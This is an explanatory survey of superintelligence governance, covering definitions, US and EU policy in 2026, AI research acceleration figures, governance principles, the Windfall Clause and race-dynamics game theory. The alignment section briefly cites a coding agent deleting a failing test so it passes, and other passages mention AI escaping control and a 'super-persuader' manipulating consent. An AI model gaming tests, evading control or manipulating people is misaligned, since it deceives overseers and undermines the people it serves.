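# Principles for governing superintelligent AI and the obstacles to international agreement

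## What superintelligence means and what it would take to govern it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and strategy. Nobody has built such a system, but a few companies are trying to. Their leaders, governments, scientists and campaigners disagree about whether anyone should, how fast, and under whose rules. A superintelligent system might produce cures and inventions faster than any human institution could. It might also escape its makers' control, or give them power that nobody else could check. Governing superintelligence means deciding who may build it and with what safeguards, and enforcing those decisions on people who would rather ignore them.

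### The basic terms

An *AI model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote line by line. *Training* is the process of setting those weights. Developers run the model on huge amounts of text and practice tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

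*Compute* means the chips and calculations needed to train and run a model. Engineers measure it in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 of these a second, so 10,000 chips running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs perform well below that maximum because chips sit idle much of the time until data reaches them. Lawmakers like the measure because it gives them a number to write into a rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

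*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work, so the same system could do an accountant's job or a chemist's. Superintelligence would outperform the best accountants, the best chemists, and the leading experts in nearly every other field. Breadth matters as much as level of skill. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't count as superintelligent because they can only play chess.

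*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users actually intend. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass may delete the test, which satisfies the wording of the instruction without fixing the code. A programmer can catch that, but catching the equivalent in a system that outthinks its supervisors is much harder. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short policy statement by three leaders of the company behind ChatGPT, described the safety of such a system as an open research question.

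*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then speeds up further research. Suppose an agent discovers a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the method to train a better agent, which finds the next improvement sooner. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), three years after its first statement, that it still did not know how to safely reach a full and aligned version of this process.

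### One word, several meanings

People who favor banning superintelligence may want quite different laws, because they do not always mean the same thing by the word. OpenAI reserved it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines it much more broadly. That definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part includes AGI, so a ban in those words would stop developers well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. One argument for this breadth is that a regulator who waits for a system that outclasses everyone may be unable to restrain it.

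The US government has added a larger source of confusion. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The phrase was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* when Trump began promoting it. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order attaches the new name to the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, so the official meaning of "Super Intelligence" is now far wider than the technical one.

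So far, only the vocabulary has changed. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains, and federal law covers the same range of technology until Congress amends it. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal departments using both that term and "super intelligence" on the same web page.

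Readers of US documents and some diplomatic texts from late September 2026 onward should therefore assume that "Super Intelligence" means AI in general unless the context shows otherwise. When Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met that month, they agreed to use the new term, and their governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The dialogue's stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI, although its name suggests talks about machines that surpass humanity. Technologists usually write the term as one word and the White House as two, but spelling helps only a little because news reports of American policy mix the forms.

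### Who could build it, and how soon

The list of candidates is short. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American; Meta and SpaceX also train large models. These are *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. The best Chinese developers, DeepSeek among them, are some months behind and short of chips. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, but a gap that wide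 probably reflects a national shortage.

So two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the developers that matter today, which should make an agreement easier than one among fifty. That may change. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of builders grows, and that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which still might not work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in concluding that development cannot be stopped, but its claim about falling costs can be judged separately from that interest.

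How much time negotiators have depends heavily on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), by October the company's agents were completing an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

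Some of that rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months. Performance was also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

Finishing tasks is different from speeding up progress, and reports on progress differ between companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It adds that the 1.9 figure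 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

These findings can all be true because research is a series of different jobs. If agents did half the work on a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. OpenAI similarly says of its own numbers that the tasks hardest to automate come to take up more of researchers' time, and that compute may limit progress as other bottlenecks ease. The evidence suggests a real but moderate acceleration at one leading company, but doesn't show whether it will spread or grow.

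Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the best data belongs to the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, but the redactions mean the public has to take the central finding largely on trust.

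### From a principle to a treaty

Nearly everyone in this debate endorses some principle, but they disagree about how far to turn principles into obligations. The options can be ranked by how binding they are.

| Step | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principle | Nobody | Anyone who cares to | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | Whoever made the promise, until they drop it | The promiser, or an auditor it lets in | Embarrassment, lost trust |
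| National law | Everyone in the state's jurisdiction | A regulator and the courts | Fines, orders to stop, prison |
| Treaty | The states that join and, through their laws, their companies | Other parties or an international inspectorate | Whatever the parties agreed, such as sanctions |

A *governance principle* states an aim, for example that superintelligence should serve the common good of humanity. In 2023, OpenAI proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the limits within which AI systems operate, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Most principles similarly lack a mechanism for carrying them out. They provide a standard for judging later rules but do not require anyone to act by a particular date.

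In a *voluntary commitment*, a named party promises to do a definite thing. One example is the White House Accord, which the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Another is a scheme from June 2026 under which federal officials may vet the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Newsday reported that developers choose whether to take part. Tech Policy Press noted that the order behind the scheme rules out any mandatory license, and that the review window had shrunk from 90 days in the draft to 30.

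Such promises can change what a company does. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable safety risk, and in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, at real cost. But OpenAI alone decided whether the risk was unacceptable, which work to halt and when to resume. A competitor under more financial pressure could have decided differently without breaking any rule.

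*National law* takes that choice away. It applies even to companies that would never have signed a pledge, and someone they did not pick checks their compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bill from Sanders and Casar, which Congress has not passed, would go much further. It would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

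Any such law must define which systems it covers. A *capability threshold*, a measured level of ability beyond which a developer must prove that it has safeguards, tracks the danger fairly directly, but testers can measure a model's abilities only after some training has taken place. Officials can apply a threshold based on training compute before training starts. But methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of danger it was set for.

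National law is also limited because it applies only within a country's jurisdiction. An American ban would bind Anthropic but not DeepSeek, which is why Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. In a *treaty*, each state accepts limits on condition that the others do. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A counterpart for superintelligence would inspect every project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. Before such an agency existed, OpenAI expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and individual countries then to impose it. Even a treaty would rely mostly on national law for enforcement, because states have the power to fine a company or close a data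 center.

An agreement between governments can still fall short of the top of the ladder. The US–China dialogue of September 2026 commits both countries to exchange views and keep a channel open for AI incidents. It does not limit either country's AI development, and the White House has not specified what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants it to go no further. In a post that Stan quotes, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become.

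## The principles proposed and the reasons behind them

Many principles for superintelligence have been written, the earliest well before any company was close to building it. They repeat the same few ideas: everyone should benefit, developers should coordinate, humans should stay in control, decisions should be legitimate, and nobody should gain unchecked power. The arguments for these ideas are mostly stronger than the wording of the principles.

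### The main statements

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *common good principle* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that people should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and let "widely shared ethical ideals" guide the work. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom wanted cooperation to start early, while nobody knew who would gain most, but saw that few people yet took the prospect of superintelligence seriously. He therefore offered a norm that almost anyone could endorse instead of a draft treaty, and expected that it would later need to be turned into more specific, checkable requirements.

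The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of researchers and company staff in California. The last of the 23 principles is close to Bostrom's, but adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Others state that AI's economic gains should be shared broadly, that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and that systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled.

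According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Asilomar organizers surveyed participants on competing wordings and kept only principles that at least 90% supported. This threshold gave the list authority but probably made it less precise, since a sentence saying who must do what by when would have lost support. The threshold also hid some disagreement. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed that nobody should assume firm limits on what future AI could do, but he disliked the implication that superhuman AI was coming soon and worried much more about job losses.

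In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It declared that its primary fiduciary duty (a duty to act in someone else's interest) was to humanity. It also made an unusually concrete promise, which commentators call *stop-and-assist*. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

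*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) takes a more theoretical approach. It examines how the special conditions of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people who already disagree, rather than defending one ethical theory. The paper compares this to a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political outlook, and its arrow shows which way someone with that outlook should move. For example, someone who gives economic equality a weight X today should give it a new weight, f_Y(X), under the conditions Y of a world with superintelligence. A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of X and may well end at different ones, but both could have reason to move in the same direction.

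They sorted the resulting aims into four groups:

- *Efficiency* is about the size of the gains. It covers progress toward safe superintelligence, techniques that make AI behave as intended, drastic stabilizing measures if the world would otherwise face catastrophe, and as little chaos as possible along the way.
- *Allocation* is about who gets what. Everyone should receive a share, many inexpensive good causes should receive something, and wealth and power should not shift more than necessary.
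- *Population* is about digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have feelings or rights. Nobody should mistreat them, and societies should plan how many to create.
- *Process* is about how decisions happen. It asks for wisdom, technical understanding, speed and rules that can adapt.

The population group has no real counterpart in the other statements. If digital people could vote and also copy themselves, whoever could pay for the most copies would win elections. A democracy would have to deny some people the vote, restrict copying, or accept that money buys votes. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary on the paper, criticizes the paper for not indicating how much of the important ground its list covers, though Bostrom and his co-authors do say that the list is incomplete.

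In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive issued a newer set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). *Democratization* means resisting the concentration of power, through wide access to AI and democratic decisions about it. *Empowerment* means giving users broad freedom, and *universal prosperity* means an excellent life for everyone. *Resilience* means working with governments and others against new dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens. *Adaptability* means OpenAI may revise its positions as it learns. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) added in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain under human control. They also wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed.

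| Statement | Broad benefit | Coordination | Human control | Legitimate decisions | Limits on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | All of humanity | Not in the principle itself | Not mentioned | Widely shared ideals | Implied |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Shared prosperity | Cooperate on safety standards | Humans choose what to delegate | Respect civic processes | Not for one state or organization |
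| OpenAI, 2018 | Benefit of all | Stop-and-assist | Safety research | No procedure given | No undue concentration |
| Bostrom and colleagues | A share for everyone | Avoid catastrophic failures to cooperate | AI behaves as intended | Wise, fast, adaptable | Avoid needless concentration |
| Altman, April 2026 | Excellent life for everyone | Work with governments and rivals at times | Technical alignment | Democratic processes | Resist consolidation |

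An aligned AI could serve humanity's ideals faithfully without being under human control. Bostrom discussed one such design, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act only where those wishes agreed. This design might satisfy the common good principle better than any government could. It would satisfy the Asilomar principle on control only if a single decision to switch it on counts as choosing what to delegate.

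The statements cover legitimacy in the least detail. They agree that decisions should reflect more than a developer's preferences, but none specifies a vote, a court or a parliament. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) give legitimacy equal standing with benefits and risks, reasoning that a few people in a handful of companies now make choices that could affect everyone, including whether to develop systems far beyond human ability.

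### Three arguments for sharing the benefits

**Everyone bears the risk.** Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Superintelligence could kill her if it could kill everyone, although she never agreed to the risk and has no financial stake in it. They argue that she should therefore, in fairness, receive part of the gains if things go well. They generalize this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which holds that people whom others expose to danger should be compensated for the exposure itself, especially if nobody could compensate them after the harm, as when it kills them.

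This argument supports a share for everyone, but not necessarily an equal one. It persuades only people who accept the fairness norm, and it doesn't settle how large a share would be enough. It is also awkward for developers, because promising the girl a payment if she survives is different from asking whether she wants to take the chance. Someone who thinks the risk is high may conclude that no share is adequate.

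**Sharing could cost the winner very little.** Giving each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year would take $304 trillion annually. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on how prices are compared between countries, or roughly six doublings. World output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take some 200 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that, after human-level machine intelligence, doublings could come every year or even every month.

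If growth were that fast, whether a state gave anything would matter far more than how much it gave. An extremely rich state might lift everyone out of poverty by giving 0.1% of its output. Bostrom and colleagues call the aim *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity.

The argument depends on the growth forecast. Even if growth is enormous, the low cost of sharing removes one excuse for refusing but doesn't give anyone a motive to share. *Superintelligence 28* also notes a complication that Bostrom himself raised. People today tire of extra yachts, but future wealth might buy extra years of life, which few people tire of. A winner who could buy more life might find even a small share expensive to give away.

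**Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence.** The contenders are therefore partly behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". He asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Most people also value their first million dollars more than their tenth, so contenders have a selfish reason to insure one another against losing.

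Suppose two equally matched rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each values a sum of money at its square root. If the winner takes everything, each rival's expected value is half of 10, or 5. If they agree beforehand that the winner will keep 80 and give 20 to the loser, each rival's expected value is half of 8.9 plus half of 4.5, or about 6.7. Both gain from the deal, even though whoever wins will later regret it. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

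As a leader emerges, rivals become less uncertain about who will win, and the leader has less reason to agree to share. If one rival in the example had a 95% chance of winning, its expected value would be 9.5 without a deal and only about 8.7 with one, so it would refuse. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would favor the common good principle beforehand, but that a party with an advantage would be unlikely to share with competitors or enemies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues conclude that states and companies are more likely to accept and honor redistribution if they commit to it before the gains arrive.

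The insurance argument also leaves out most of humanity, because it gives the contenders a reason to share only with one another. The girl in Azerbaijan isn't behind a veil of ignorance, since she can be quite sure that her village will not build superintelligence first. Her claim to a share rests on fairness, or on the hope that a very rich winner would be generous because it could easily afford to be.

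Two further reasons for sharing concern justice and safety. *Democratising AI* (2023) suggests that distributing profits more widely would compensate people for the centuries of human work in AI's training data. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, an Asilomar signatory, told the Future of Life Institute that a more equal world would contain fewer people inclined to misuse AI.

### The Windfall Clause

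The most developed attempt to turn broad benefit into an obligation is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed brackets like those of an income tax. The brackets depend on a firm's profit as a share of world output, so inflation or ordinary growth would not trigger them. The paper's example is a firm with an annual profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed with a longer report of the same name.

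| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give up just under 10% of its profit, or about $61 a year for each of eight billion people. That falls well short of the abundance the principles promise. A firm whose profits equaled half of world output would owe much more, about $58 trillion, or some $7,300 per person. So the proposal mainly insures against one company taking over a huge part of the economy, and does little about the inequality that might come before that.

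Companies might sign because the promise costs them little today. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected present cost of $649 million, at a 10% discount rate, for a firm that has a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe the same sum every year forever. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The estimate looks low, since a simple calculation on the same assumptions gives nearly $1 billion, but a large company could afford even that.

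The legal argument also depends on judging the promise as of the time the company makes it. American courts generally let directors donate corporate money if they could reasonably expect some benefit to the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay on the day he received them.

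O'Keefe and colleagues concede to critics that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but reply that a clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. Somebody would still have to choose the recipients. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* relays the objection that a variant giving the chief executive this role would move money from a broad base of shareholders to one person.

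Enforcement is the harder problem. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher pointed out that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape such a clause for a single year. Under the brackets above, it would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is a smaller incentive but still enough to justify very large legal fees. Winning in court might not help the public either. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, ordinary damages would probably undercompensate the other party to the contract, and judges often could not order a stronger remedy, so the clause could be "practically unenforceable". *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* treats this as a serious defect of the whole idea.

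From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI had a similar arrangement, under which investors' profits were capped and everything above the cap belonged to the controlling nonprofit. The company removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. The nonprofit instead received about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, and a right to more if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has published neither the details of the old caps nor the full terms of that right, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the public gained or lost.

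The trade probably favors the public if OpenAI does moderately well, since a large shareholding is valuable long before profits reach a cap. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the cap mattered most if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, which is the scenario the Charter was about.

### Where the principles conflict

A developer that gives everyone powerful AI also gives it to the few people who would use it to make a pathogen. Altman acknowledges this danger and proposes defenses that work against any pathogen, along with caution where the effects are uncertain. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He is right to admit this, but the principles include no rule for deciding when to make that trade. His own example favors access, since he now thinks OpenAI's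 worry in 2019 about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early and weak model, was misplaced. That lesson may not apply to models that can do much more harm, because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

Speed and consent also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues argue that events could move too fast for ordinary treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify. They want a way to make decisions quickly and carry them out worldwide, but that would leave little time to consult the people affected. As an alternative, they suggest in parentheses slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. That would protect consent, but it requires coordination that is missing. In an emergency, they would consider intensive global surveillance or a single world authority, either of which would be hard to reconcile with the principle against concentrated power.

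Consent might mean little if AI becomes persuasive enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so a population could vote for an arrangement because a machine had convinced it to. They suggest treating a person's agreement as valid only if that person had a capable AI adviser of their own, much as the law gives children extra protection. Someone would then have to confirm that the adviser was trustworthy.

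OpenAI's plan of June 2026 also has conflicting goals. Altman and Pachocki make an automated AI researcher one of the company's main goals, but they want the world to be able to slow development so that safety can keep pace. They reconcile the two by arguing that people cannot make enough progress on alignment without AI's help. That could be true, but the automated researcher would also make models more capable, and the plan does not specify how much of the researcher's effort would go to safety.

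### Principles nobody could break

Most of these principles are not testable, because an outsider can't tell from them who must do what, and when. The Asilomar principles ask people to plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care" and to empower "as many people as possible". OpenAI's Charter forbids helping to concentrate power "unduly", but a company could argue that almost any concentration of power is not undue. The common good principle is also hard to test, since every developer believes, or at least claims, that its product benefits humanity.

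The stop-and-assist commitment in OpenAI's Charter is more specific, since it identifies a party, an action and an approximate trigger. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how near it was to AGI, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The question of when the commitment applies is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic and Google are also at the frontier.

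The promise has some official backing because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, required OpenAI's new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as a condition of the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain noted, however, that the commitment does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to stop-and-assist and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. Altman's five principles do not repeat the promise. They anticipate periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" before proceeding, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to stop competing.

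OpenAI's statements of its mission have loosened too. Fortune (2026) compared the company's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the mission included helping to build safe AI, making its benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and working without needing a financial return. The current mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim, a critic quoted in Fortune, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. The Charter and the agreements with the attorneys general do cover safety, which makes the omission less serious. However, no later wording replaces "evenly", which was a standard that someone could have measured.

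### Whether OpenAI's text serves OpenAI

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* criticizes Altman for leaving out a future in which many providers compete. He presents only two futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people everywhere hold it. If decentralization means that everyone has access, OpenAI can stay at the center and still call itself decentralizing. The article also questions how decisions can be democratic while AI companies put millions into political lobbying.

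Altman openly acknowledges the link to the business. He writes that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue, owning more of the supply chain and building data centers around the world may "look weird". He argues that prosperity can reach everyone only if AI becomes cheap, which requires far more infrastructure and better technology. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, whose benefits grew as power lines reached rural homes. They want every person on Earth to have a "personal AGI".

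The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. Scarce computing capacity keeps prices high, and poor people gain nothing from a service they cannot afford. But the same investments would make sense for a company that only wanted to sell more AI, so they are weak evidence about motive. Cheap AI also would not reach everyone by itself. In 2023, only 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, according to figures cited by Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

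Access is also only one meaning of "democratization". Having an excellent AI assistant doesn't give a customer a share of its maker's profits or a vote on what the company builds next. *Democratising AI* treats the distribution of profits as a separate goal, with mechanisms such as taxes and the Windfall Clause. Altman touches on both profits and votes, writing that governments "may need to consider new economic models" and that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. Those suggestions depend on other people acting, while OpenAI already sells the access he describes.

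## Why rivals race and when cooperation pays

A developer that slows down for safety may achieve little if its rivals carry on, which is why so many statements of principle include calls for coordination. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when rivals would keep an agreement out of self-interest and when each would be tempted to break it. The answer depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology is and how much each would mind losing the race.

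### One choice, two games

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, both score 0. If one state builds it first and keeps control, that state scores 10 and its rival scores −10. If the winner loses control, both score −90. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. This example comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, and the scores are illustrative. The table gives one state's average score when the winner has a 5% or a 20% chance of losing control.

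| The state | Its rival | Score at 5% risk | Score at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses | Races | −14 | −26 |

Racing alone at 5% risk, for example, yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival races. So both states race and end up with −4.5, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

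At 20% risk, each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. The game is now a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. An agreement is therefore possible, but it requires the states to trust each other.

With these scores, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is above 4 in 9, or about 44%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* that the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence it needs. They conclude that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

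In this example, the switch between the two games happens at a 10% risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, the switch would happen at 1%. The essay replied to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The switch happens at 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, which few people who worry about extinction would accept.

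*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result without assuming that the loser suffers. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and haste by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A cautious country facing a hasty one has a chance x of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country that rushes against a cautious rival gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting c. A shared loss of 10 would not stop the race, but a loss of 30 could.

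In a second version of the model, countries also earn money in each round before AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if steady development earns more in those rounds than rushing does. In today's market, rushing seems more likely to pay better, because a company with a better AI model can sell it immediately.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Developers also choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

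A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its system would be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's system is safe times the value of a rival's safe win. The follower stays behind as long as

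s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader that chose a safety level above Δ/e would give the follower a reason to overtake, while one that chose a lower level would run extra risk without any benefit. The stable safety level is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety, lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster |
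|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Nobody knows how to measure Δ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts, but their pattern is still informative. A close race between enemies is the most dangerous kind, and either a longer lead or less enmity makes it safer. The benefit of a longer lead is part of the case for keeping democracies well ahead.

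Enmity (e) here covers everything a team would lose by coming second, so a credible promise to share the gains reduces it. In the earlier example, two rivals value money at the square root of its amount. If they agree that the winner of a prize of 100 will give 20 to the loser, the loser's outcome is worth half as much as the winner's, and e falls from 1 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, that deal doubles the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.2.

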